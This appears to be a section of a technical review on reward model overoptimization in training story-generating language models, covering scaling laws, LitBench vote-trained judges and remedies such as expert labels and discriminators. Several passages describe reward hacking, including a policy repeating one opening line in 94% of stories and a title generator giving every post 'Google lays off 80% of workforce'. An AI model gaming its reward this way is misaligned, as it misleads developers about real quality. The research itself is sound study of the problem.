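To find the turning point, researchers have to measure quality separately from the reward. Asking people at every stage of training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second reward model instead. This gold model, with six billion parameters, labelled pairs of responses from a policy, and smaller proxy models were trained on those labels. The researchers then optimized policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The policies were GPT-3 models answering general instructions, so the numbers are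 dated, but later studies have kept the design.

The team measured how far each policy had moved by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. For every response the new policy writes, take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier that response has become, and average the results. The unit is the nat. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed two curves:

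Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh it. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could move further before their gold scores fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

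The amount of training data also limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to four billion. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, more drift brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. The logarithm makes extra data slow to pay off. By this formula, ten times as many pairs as LitBench's 43,827 would raise the limit by only about 10%.

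That estimate is too favorable to LitBench. In both studies, the proxies learned from responses that a policy had written, whereas a LitBench judge learns from Reddit stories, so the text it scores is unfamiliar from the generator's first training step. The theory of Aouad and colleagues also assumes that each response's quality is independent of every other's, so comparisons give no information about responses that were never compared. Under that assumption, votes on human stories could not improve machine stories at all. Real reward models do generalize between texts, but the formula cannot predict how well they generalize from human stories to machine ones.

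### How far selection and training can move a policy

For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence has an exact value. Suppose a fraction u of a policy's drafts score below a particular draft. Keeping the best of n makes that draft n·u^(n−1) times as likely to appear. Averaging the logarithm of this over the drafts that selection keeps gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64, the number of drafts per prompt in the LitBench reader study, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or 3.17 nats. Even n = 60,000 gives only 10 nats.

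Choosing the best of n drafts can make any draft at most n times as likely, which limits how common selection can make a rare habit. If two in a hundred drafts end by revealing that the narrator was dead all along, and the reward model always ranks those first, the best of 64 will have that ending 73% of the time. If only one draft in 100,000 has it, the best of 64 will have it for fewer than one in a thousand prompts.

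Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced. An ending that turns up once and scores well becomes slightly more likely, so it turns up again sooner. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no penalty for drifting. Adding a penalty worked much like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though the team warns that this may depend on the training settings.

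KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, however. Reinforcement learning diverged far more for the same improvement, since a policy can change without affecting the proxy or gold score. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher gold peak. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats is therefore not necessarily worse than one with a divergence of three.

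DPO can also overoptimize, even in its original form, which trains on a fixed set of pairs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with one to seven billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge quality. With weak limits on drift, the models peaked after about a quarter of the data and then got worse. The curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these results well.

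### A story generator trained on LitBench's votes

Raychev and colleagues applied the proxy-and-gold design to fiction. Every model in their main experiments comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and the votes reach the story generator in four stages:

1. A 32-billion-parameter model learned from LitBench's votes and matched them on 79% of held-out pairs. This is the gold judge.
2. The gold judge relabelled about 21,800 other pairs of human stories. Its verdicts replaced the votes as the labels for the next stage.
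3. Proxy judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce the gold judge's verdicts. Answer-only judges learned to write the letter directly. Thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them only for the final letter.
4. The proxies trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO. A policy wrote two stories for each r/WritingPrompts premise, and the proxy judged them in both orders. The trainer discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out.

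Each remaining pair has a winner, y⁺, and a loser, y⁻. The policy π then trains to reduce the DPO loss:

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

Here π(y) is the probability that the current policy writes story y for the premise, and π_ref(y) is the same probability under a frozen reference model. The form is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss, with β times a log probability ratio in place of each story's score. (This β is a setting the developer chooses, unrelated to the β in the overoptimization curves.)

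β controls how far the policy can usefully drift from the reference. When the two match, the loss is 0.69. Suppose training moves the log ratio to +10 for the winner and −10 for the loser. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.13 and the pair has little further effect. With β = 0.02, the setting in most of the runs, the loss falls only to 0.51, so the pair continues to move the policy in the same direction.

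Every ten training steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of LitBench premises. The gold judge and the proxy then compared stories from different stages of training, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means winning about 91%. Ratings from different judges or different sets of policies cannot be compared directly, because the scale depends on both.

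### More accurate judges, lower-rated stories

At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did. A thinking judge with four billion parameters agreed with the gold judge on 83.2% of human pairs, up from 60.0% before training. It would agree with the actual votes less often, because the gold judge disagrees with them on about a fifth of pairs. If the two judges' errors were unrelated, the thinking judge would match the votes on about 69% of pairs.

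But the answer-only judges usually trained the better policies by the gold judge's ratings. The table compares the highest gold rating that each kind of judge produced at any point in training:

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
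| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges led in seven of the eight settings. The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. The intervals reflect only the limited number of comparisons between stories. Each setting had one training run per kind of judge, and a second run might have given a different result. If neither kind of judge were better and the settings were independent, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 7% of the time.

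It is also unclear whether reasoning was the cause, because the two kinds of judge learned by different methods. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a thinking judge may learn reasoning that leads to the right letter on human stories but becomes unreliable on the policy's output.

Static accuracy can mislead because it counts every error equally, while training spreads some errors and suppresses others. Suppose judge A picks the story readers prefer 80% of the time, whatever the stories contain. Judge B always picks the preferred story, with one exception: it favours any story with a dead narrator over one without, and readers always prefer the other. Their accuracy depends on how many of the policy's drafts have that ending:

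| Drafts with a dead narrator | Judge A's accuracy | Judge B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 80% | 90.5% |

B looks like the better judge at the start, but a policy trained on its verdicts uses the ending more and more. A policy trained on A's verdicts drops the ending, because stories with it lose four times out of five. By the last row, both stories in most pairs have the ending, so B's accuracy has recovered, and even a test on the final policy's own drafts would miss the damage.

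Raychev and colleagues point out that two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions, depending on which pairs they get wrong. They also saved a thinking judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. The gold judge rated the policy trained with the step-250 version, which had 79.2% static accuracy, above the one trained with the step-300 version, which had 82.3%. Among summarization models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy on preference pairs and the quality of the summaries.

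### A run in which the ratings diverged

The clearest sign of overoptimization comes from a four-billion-parameter policy trained with a thinking judge of the same size. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 502 by step 460, while its rating under the training judge rose from 1808 to 1972. At these ratings, a story from step 460 would beat one from step 320 about 72% of the time under the training judge, but only 15% of the time under the gold judge.

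The gold rating was still 577 at step 450 and fell about 75 points in the next ten steps, so the size of the drop depends on the step chosen. Other thinking runs also tended to decline late in training. Across the eight settings, policies trained with thinking judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak gold rating and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

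The experiment also included judges that were not trained on the gold judge's labels. With an untrained thinking judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 542 at step 460. The policy with the trained thinking judge had fallen to 502 by then, although ten steps earlier it had led by 577 to 414. Training the thinking judge therefore gave the policy a much higher peak but no secure lead late in the run. With the answer-only judge, training kept the policy ahead throughout, with a peak of 961 compared with 476 without training.

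Raychev and colleagues treat the diverging ratings as a disagreement between two judges and do not claim that people would like the later stories less. Readers could test that with a hundred comparisons between stories from steps 320 and 460. The sampling error would be about five points, easily small enough to distinguish between the two judges' predictions of 72% and 15%.

### Larger judges and looser limits

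Larger judges generally trained policies that the gold judge rated higher, even when the judge doing the training was larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to peak ratings of 1488, 1549 and 1719 on the scale shared by all the main runs. The pattern was less regular for thinking judges. The policy reached 1507 with the 8-billion judge but only 1451 with the 14-billion one.

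Larger policies also reached higher ratings, but under a thinking judge their ratings began to decline sooner. With a four-billion-parameter thinking judge, the largest policy peaked around step 130, the four-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training. A more capable policy may find the judge's weaknesses faster. Gao and colleagues found no such effect with two policy sizes. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the larger policy had diverged less after the same number of steps.

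Loosening the limit on drift, by reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002, also raised the peak gold rating from about 378 to 1122 in runs with an answer-only judge, though not every reduction in between raised it. These runs appear to have been on the rising part of the overoptimization curve, where more drift still improves the gold rating. They lasted about 260 steps, so a decline could have come later.

### The same opening line in 94% of stories

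The gold ratings missed at least one serious fault. In the run with a four-billion-parameter policy and an answer-only judge of the same size, the version of the policy that the gold judge rated highest began 94% of its stories with the same line, even though the premises were all different.

A pairwise judge compares only two stories at a time, so it cannot detect an opening line that recurs across a thousand stories, and the DPO loss does not penalise the repetition either. When only one story in a pair opens with the line, the line becomes more likely each time that story wins. When both stories open with it, its probability contributes the same amount to both log ratios and cancels out of the loss exactly. A line that wins slightly more often than it loses can therefore spread through the policy's output, after which the verdicts do nothing to bring back varied openings.

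Best-of-n selection is less prone to this. An opening could appear in 94% of best-of-64 stories only if at least 4.3% of ordinary drafts already had it.

Raychev and colleagues do not report how often the policy used the line before training. According to *Narrative Flattening* (2026), ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant, already reduces the thematic, emotional and stylistic variety of its fiction, so some sameness was probably there from the start. It is also unclear whether the line itself helped stories win or merely appeared in stories that won for other reasons. Cutting the opening from both stories in each pair and running the judge again would help show which.

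### What a vote-trained gold judge can detect

Gao and colleagues defined the gold judge's score as the true measure of quality in their experiment. For fiction, the gold judge is only a substitute for readers, and no people read the policies' stories. It was trained on votes for human-written stories, and its 79% accuracy was measured on the same kind of text, so it may judge machine prose as unreliably as the proxies it is supposed to check.

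The experiment therefore can't detect errors that the gold judge and the proxies share. Suppose they all give a story two extra points for ending on a tidy moral, while readers subtract one. If a policy adds a moral to every story, the experiment records an improvement even though readers like the stories less. Shared errors are likely because the proxies learned from the gold judge's verdicts and started from models in the same family.

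Raychev and colleagues had a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compare a small sample of stories from the policies' gold peaks in two settings. Qwen3-235B is a much larger model and was not trained on the votes. It chose the answer-only version over the thinking version in 42 of 80 comparisons (95% interval 42% to 63%), with 17 of 40 in one setting and 25 of 40 in the other. The team calls this inconclusive.

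The result is weak evidence about which kind of judge trains better policies, but it casts doubt on the size of the gold judge's preference. In those two settings, the answer-only policies led by 135 and 269 Elo points. A second judge with the same preferences would have given them about 60 wins out of 80, or about 50 even at the low ends of both intervals. The second judge had different instructions and considered each pair in only one order, which may explain some of the gap. The gold judge also picked which version of each policy to compare, which probably contributed because the highest of many noisy ratings tends to be too high.

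### Do judges return to their original preferences?

Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that judges revert to their original models' preferences when a policy's output becomes unfamiliar. If so, this could explain part of the answer-only advantage. The gold judge and the answer-only proxies have the same format and similar original models, so they might revert to the same preferences. Policies trained with answer-only judges would then get high gold ratings because their judges resembled the gold judge, even if readers liked the stories no better.

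The team proposes comparing the gold judge with the same model before fine-tuning, on pairs of human-written stories and on pairs a policy generates early and late in its training. If the hypothesis is right, the two models should agree least on the human pairs and most on the late ones, perhaps 60% and 85% of the time.

Late pairs might simply be easier to judge. If one story in each pair had collapsed into nonsense, almost any two judges would agree. Adding an unrelated judge would help test this. If the gold judge's agreement with that judge rose just as much, easier pairs would be the better explanation. A rise only in its agreement with its parent would favour the hypothesis.

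The consequences would also depend on what the original preferences are. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* followed two families of seven-billion-parameter models through the usual stages of post-training, testing the models at each stage as both writers and judges of short stories. The models' own stories became more predictable, by 7% to 9% per token in one family and about 24% in the other, but their preference for predictable writing as judges hardly increased. Their judgments became more influenced by the length of a story and by which story came first. If Qwen3 models behave similarly, a judge that returned to its original preferences might start rewarding length again, which LitBench's filtering had trained it to ignore. Judging every pair in both orders guards against the effect of order.

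### Other runs with similar rewards

In a second experiment, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trains a policy on 12,414 LitBench premises, with rewards from the original LitBench reward model, an eight-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model that Fein and colleagues released. The researchers then test successive versions of the policy on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, where a language model grades the stories, so this check does not depend on the votes. They count it as reward hacking if the benchmark score falls while the reward keeps rising.

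This design can expose errors that a vote-trained gold judge would share with the reward model. It cannot show what readers think, because the benchmark's grader has its own biases and may favor the same machine habits. The policy also trains on premises from the reward model's training set, so the reward model has already been trained on human stories written for them. A drop in quality on these premises would be especially worrying, since less familiar premises should be harder for the reward model to judge.

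Judges that reason before answering can still train good story generators. The reward model in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) was trained first on reasoning written by stronger models and then on preference data, and it agreed with human judgements of creativity 68% of the time. The generator trained with it outperformed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in overall story quality. The study examines reasoning rewards rather than Reddit votes, but its result is a reason not to generalize from the seven settings in which answer-only judges did better.

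Outside fiction, the developer Corbitt (2025) describes a policy that exploited a reward model trained on upvotes. In the conference talk *How to Train Your Agent*, Corbitt recalls training a model to write titles for posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, using a reward model that had learned from existing posts and their upvotes. For about the first thousand steps, the titles improved in the judgement of Corbitt, a regular reader of the site. Around step 1,200 the reward jumped. The policy was now giving every post the same title, "Google lays off 80% of workforce", regardless of its content.

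Corbitt concedes that the title probably would get upvotes, so the reward model may have predicted voters' reactions correctly. But it did not account for whether the title accurately described the post, presumably because people seldom give their posts entirely unrelated titles. Adding a language model to check each title against its post fixed the problem.

A developer who stopped the Hacker News run at step 1,000 would have considered it a success. Published ratings for the main LitBench-derived runs cover only about 460 steps. Steps in the two projects are not equivalent, but a policy that looks stable at the end of a short run could still learn an exploit later. Anyone who read two of the Hacker News titles would have noticed that exploit, but if a story generator learned to end every story on the same kind of moral, the pattern could go unnoticed for much longer.

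## Training data and methods meant to close the gap

A reward model can learn to penalize the faults of machine-written prose only if its training data contain them, so the obvious fix is to add machine-written stories to the training pairs. Xia and colleagues first tried the simplest version, training a reward model on pairs of human-written and machine-written stories with the human story labelled as better. It scored below 30% on StoryRMB, where guessing scores 25%.

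A Bradley-Terry model learns little from pairs it already separates well, which helps explain the failure. If the machine stories all share a surface cue, such as very even paragraph lengths, the model can separate nearly every pair by that cue alone. Once the human story leads by 5 points, the gradient on each score has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, which leaves about a seventy-fifth of the initial signal for learning about plot and character.

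Learning the cue did not even enable the model to recognize human prose in general. A model that could do only that would have scored about 59%, getting all 509 sets with a human winner right and a quarter of the other 624. The cue may have been specific to the language models that wrote the training stories.

### StoryReward

For their final model, StoryReward, Xia and colleagues built 93,729 pairs in which authorship is a less useful shortcut:

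- About 6,000 readership pairs contain two human-written stories from Douban, a Chinese website. The stories share a genre or come from the same author's column, and GPT-4o wrote a premise that fits both. The label favours the story with more readers.
- About 30,000 rewriting pairs contain a human-written story and a version in which a language model changed one aspect, such as the ending. The label favours the original.
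- About 10,000 continuation pairs contain two machine-written stories. One generator saw part of a human original and the other did not. The label favours the story by the generator that saw it.
- The rest, about half the total, also contain two machine-written stories, but the labels come from language models. Either a larger model chose the better story, or the researchers assumed that a larger model's story was better than a smaller one's.

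Some rewrites follow instructions to use more poetic language or show more of the characters' inner conflicts, and these are labelled worse than the originals. This gives StoryReward evidence against ornate prose and constant introspection. LitBench's votes are unlikely to provide that evidence because they tend to favour introspection.

However, a rewrite could also improve a weak story, and the team checked only 20 samples to test its assumption that the human originals are better. Even if all 20 supported the assumption, up to about 14% of these labels could be wrong, or about 4,200 of the rewriting pairs. The team checked another 20 samples to test the labels on the continuation pairs.

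StoryReward built on Qwen3 8B scored 75.0% on StoryRMB, up from 53.5% for the untrained model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same data raised the score from 24.3% to 61.4%. The two versions used different learning rates, but the remaining gap of nearly 14 points suggests that the choice of base model still matters after training on more than 90,000 pairs.

To see which kinds of pairs helped, the researchers replaced one kind at a time with the same number of pairs comparing a larger model's story with a smaller model's. Without the rewriting pairs, the Qwen version's score fell to 69.9%. Without the readership pairs, the reported average was 73.9%, but the five category scores behind it average 75.0%, so there may have been no loss. There were only a fifth as many readership pairs as rewriting pairs. StoryRMB also favors training on the rewriting pairs, because 509 of its labels rest on the same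 assumption that the human story is better.

StoryReward did well on the sets with a human winner but lagged on the machine-only sets. Xia and colleagues suggest that it has trouble picking the best of several similar machine stories, which is what best-of-n selection requires.

People did check StoryReward's selections, though. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators ranked each set independently, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. Each reward model then picked a story from every set, and the researchers compared the picks by their human rankings. StoryReward chose the lower-ranked story less than 30% of the time.

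This result is more relevant to best-of-n selection than the StoryRMB score, because people judged only machine-written stories, all from one generator. But it shows only that StoryReward chose better stories than other reward models, none of which were trained on LitBench's votes. Those models may have done little better than chance. The team could compare StoryReward with chance by using the rankings it already has to calculate the average rank of StoryReward's picks. Random picks would average 8.5 out of 16.

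The human stories in the training data may also have introduced a new bias. StoryReward's picks on StoryRMB scored 11.8% higher than the labelled winners on a measure of how many sentences are very short or very long. When StoryReward picked the wrong story, its pick scored 12.8% higher. A policy trained on this reward could learn to alternate fragments with very long sentences, whether or not that improved the story.

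### Labels from professional writers

Chakrabarty and colleagues kept machine drafts in the training data but took the labels from professional writers. They trained reward models on the original and edited versions of 1,000 LAMP paragraphs, with each version scored for quality from 1 to 10. The most accurate model was trained both to choose the edited version and to predict the scores. It averaged 74.3% on the Writing Quality benchmark, compared with 53.2% for the LitBench model trained on votes.

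| Dataset | Vote-trained model | Expert-edit model | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 50.2% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice | 47.2% | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| LAMP | 47.8% | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | 66.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | 53.8% | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The last column is for Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text. Pangram got every Synthetic Mirror pair right just by identifying the machine-written paragraph, so the expert-edit model could have scored its 99.8% there without judging quality. Without that dataset, the expert-edit model's average is 68%.

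LAMP is a better test because both versions began as a machine draft, so recognizing machine text helps much less. The expert-edit model beat the vote-trained one by 25 points on it, but its training pairs came from the same corpus, so it may have learned those particular editors' habits. The two models did equally well on Style Mimic's human pairs. On LM Arena's user votes, the expert-edit model scored at chance. It had apparently learned what professionals dislike in short passages of machine prose, which does not predict what the site's users choose. This training also did not help with StoryRMB's much longer stories, where the model scored 24.0%.

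Nine professional writers then tested the model on new machine text. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of literary fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Versions of the same two models, fine-tuned on LAMP's edits, produced 20 revisions of each draft. The researchers discarded any revision that the reward model scored below the draft. Three writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen revision and the highest-scoring revision, where 1 is best:

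| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring revision | 1.58 |
| Random revision | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

The highest-scoring revision's average rank of 1.58 out of three means that it won about 71% of its comparisons with the other two versions. The writers agreed with the reward model in 66% of all comparisons, and in 72.2% of those where the scores differed by more than one point.

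Individual writers chose the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. The best few of many drafts often have similar scores, so the 55% figure may better describe how well the model chooses among them.

In another check, the team applied the professionals' edits to LAMP's test paragraphs one at a time, and the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit. The model's scores can therefore reflect small improvements in wording, while the vote-trained model's chance-level result on LAMP gives no evidence that its scores can. Neither check covered complete stories.

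### Human critiques

A judge that only has to answer "A" or "B" can be right for a bad reason, and ordinary training rewards it anyway. *EnGRICH* also rewards a generative reward model for writing a critique that covers the points a human critic would raise. One auxiliary model lists the key points for a pair, and another marks each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated. If m points are covered, u are missing and e are misstated, the critique's score is

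2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers four points, omits two and misstates one scores 8/12, or 0.67. The judge receives a reward of 1 plus a multiple of this score if it chooses the right response, and nothing if it chooses the wrong one. A correct choice therefore receives a larger reward when the judge explains it better.

The 12,000 human critiques come from HelpSteer3, a dataset of general assistant tasks, so they are not a collection of expert comments on fiction. A language model turned them into the key points used in training. LitBench's votes are part of the other 48,000 examples, which have a preferred response but no critique.

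The table shows the accuracy of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model before training, after training on verdicts alone, and after training with critiques:

| Test set | Untrained | Verdicts only | *EnGRICH* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench, human stories | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| LM Arena, machine writing | 59.6% | 61.9% | 65.2% |

The LM Arena result is more relevant here because people had chosen between two pieces of machine writing. The critique-trained judge's accuracy was 65.2%, well above the vote-trained LitBench model's 53.8% on the same pairs. But the untrained Gemma model already had about half of that lead, so the critiques cannot explain that half. Accuracy fell to 62.1% when the researchers removed only the reward for critique quality, which suggests that critiques of general tasks can help a little with judging creative writing.

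The researchers also used the judge to train a policy on HelpSteer3's general prompts. This raised the policy's score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, from 15.2 to 21.4. Training with the verdicts-only judge instead raised it to 19.2. GPT-5.5 evaluated the writing, and no people checked the gain.

### A reasoning judge trained on screenwriters' choices

*Rewarding Creativity* includes a human test of a trained story generator. The paper's reward model reads a story's background, character profiles and outline, then writes a comparison of two continuations before choosing one. Professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs for training but didn't explain their choices, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate the reasons. They kept about 1,400 examples in which Gemini's choice matched the screenwriters' regardless of the order in which the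 two stories were presented.

Reinforcement learning then used the remaining human labels and pairs on which several language models agreed. An appendix describes the sources differently from the main text, attributing the preference data to machine annotation but also mentioning human judgements. None of the reward model's preference data came from Reddit votes, but it is unclear how much came from the screenwriters.

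The 32-billion-parameter reward model matched screenwriters' labels on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 54.1% for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size, 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sampling error is about four points either way, too small to explain the lead over the Bradley-Terry model.

In the LitBench experiments, by contrast, training a judge to write out its reasons lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. The studies differ in their data, training and base models, so the cause is uncertain. Reasoning may help more when a story must follow an outline, because a judge can check each required event. A Reddit vote may depend on whether a joke is funny, which is harder to work out step by step.

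Human annotators then compared the trained generator's stories with those of other systems for 300 new prompts:

| Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same generator before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A generator trained with a Bradley-Terry reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The second row combines two changes, because the generators differed in both their reward models and how their training weighted the rewards. When the researchers changed only the reward model, the generator trained with the reasoning judge won 62.7% of comparisons, which is direct evidence that a more accurate judge led to stories people preferred. Nobody has published a comparable human test of a generator trained on a LitBench reward.

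The annotators in this test compared two stories at a time, so they had little chance to notice an opening or a name that recurs across hundreds of stories. The generator had also already been trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, so the same reward might help an ordinary chatbot less.

### Giving unusual stories more weight

A policy can also learn from votes without a separate reward model. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, used DPO on human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts, with upvotes as the sign of quality. To keep the policy from settling on one kind of story, they multiplied each pair's loss by the preferred story's deviation, its average distance from the other stories for the same prompt.

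Three stories about a dog on the moon might include two comic adventures, at a distance of 0.2 from each other, and a ghost story at a distance of 0.8 from both. Each adventure has a deviation of 0.5 and the ghost story has 0.8, so a pair that the ghost story wins counts 1.6 times as much as one that an adventure wins. Popular but unusual stories therefore have more influence on the policy.

This method avoids using a vote-trained judge to score machine prose during training. Chung and colleagues had also tried reinforcement learning with a reward model, but their pilot runs failed. They note that a robust reward model for creative writing is hard to build because evaluation is subjective.

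The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports that the texts became 23% more diverse while quality fell by 5% "according to Reddit's reward system", which suggests that the quality score was also derived from Reddit's votes. If so, the score could miss the same machine faults as any other vote-trained model, and the 5% is weak evidence of what readers would think. But Chung and colleagues also asked people to compare their method with ordinary DPO and GPT-4o, and they report that this evaluation supported their claim of more variety at similar quality.

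A policy can become more varied by one measure and still be repetitive in other ways. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that emotional arcs and types of opening became less varied even under training methods designed to preserve diversity. Its preliminary diagnosis is that the policy exploited and amplified preference signals.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) rewards some of these higher-level differences directly. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of stories, and a language model labels each story's genre, style, tone and named entities. A story that passes basic checks, such as following the prompt and reaching an ending, gets a higher reward if its labels are less common in the group. Diversity was on average more than 9% higher than with other methods. Human annotators agreed with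 the language model's labels 89.9% of the time, almost as often as with each other (91.6%). This confirms that the labels are accurate, but it doesn't show whether people liked the stories.

The group is also too small to catch many clichés. With eight stories per prompt, the reward drops if several of them name a character "Elara", but not if only one does. A policy could therefore use the name in an eighth of all its stories, once per prompt, without penalty.

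### Popular human stories as a moving standard

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, compare the policy's output with human fiction throughout training. Their method uses two signals. A language model judges whether each new story is better than a human-written story for the same prompt. A second model, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a person wrote the new story. The reward is

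1 × D if the judge prefers the new story, and 0 otherwise

The researchers used Reddit scores only to pick about 25,000 popular stories as examples of human writing. They retrained the discriminator alongside the policy, each time on human stories and the policy's latest output. Neither model learned from comparisons between more and less popular stories.

An ideal discriminator would give a story with a certain set of traits the value

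D = h / (h + m)

where h is how often those traits occur in human stories and m is how often they occur in the policy's. If 10% of human stories and 50% of the policy's are ominous, and nothing else distinguishes them, an ominous story gets 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. A tone found in 20% of human stories and 5% of the policy's gets 0.8. As the policy writes fewer ominous stories, the value for that tone rises, and it reaches 0.5 when the two frequencies match. The penalty for a habit therefore depends on how common it has become across the policy's stories, which no fixed judge of single stories can measure.

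The researchers tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge during training and GPT-5.5 as a separate judge for the final evaluation. Llama's win rate against human stories, as judged by GPT-5.5, rose from 2% to 22%. Training only on Gemini's verdicts gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods.

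Damani and colleagues also tried the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Even the strongest setting did not keep the stories as close to human fiction as the discriminator did. A penalty on word probabilities is imprecise for this purpose, because an ominous story can use words that the starting model would often have used anyway.

GPT-5.5, not people, chose the winning stories and labelled the tone and style. It may share some preferences with the training judge, so a study with human readers could give different results. With 200 test prompts, the 22% could easily be anywhere from 16% to 28%.

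The discriminator is also limited by what it reads. When it read the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter. The researchers therefore gave it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. These descriptions would probably leave out the exact opening sentence, so this discriminator might not have detected the same opening line in 94% of stories.

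### Cost, coverage and age

Professional labels are expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers $100 to rank ten sets of three short texts. Each ranking provides three comparisons, so at that rate it would cost about $146,000 to have one writer label each pair in a dataset the size of LitBench's training set. Complete stories would cost more because they take longer to read. LAMP's short paragraphs are cheaper to label, but a reward model cannot learn from them whether an ending works or a subplot develops.

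Synthetic flaws cost much less and can cover whole stories, but they may differ from the flaws of real machine fiction. Training StoryER on deliberately broken stories taught it to recognize incoherence but made it worse at comparing machine stories. StoryReward's rewrites are more realistic because a language model wrote the changed parts. But if only the ending of a human story is changed, the characters and the rest of the plot are still a person's work, so comparing the two versions offers little evidence about faults that run through an entire machine story, such as the lack of a subplot.

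Both kinds of data also go out of date. LAMP's drafts came from models released in 2024. StoryReward's machine-only pairs came mostly from open models of a similar age, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. A developer who uses either reward model on a current generator faces a smaller version of the original problem, because the training data includes no stories from that generator.

Damani and colleagues keep their discriminator current by retraining it on whatever the policy writes, which requires no new labels. The discriminator learns how machine stories differ from popular human ones, but not which of those differences readers dislike. In several blind comparisons, general readers preferred the machine's prose. If they preferred it for a trait more common in machine writing than in human writing, the discriminator would train the policy to show less of that trait.
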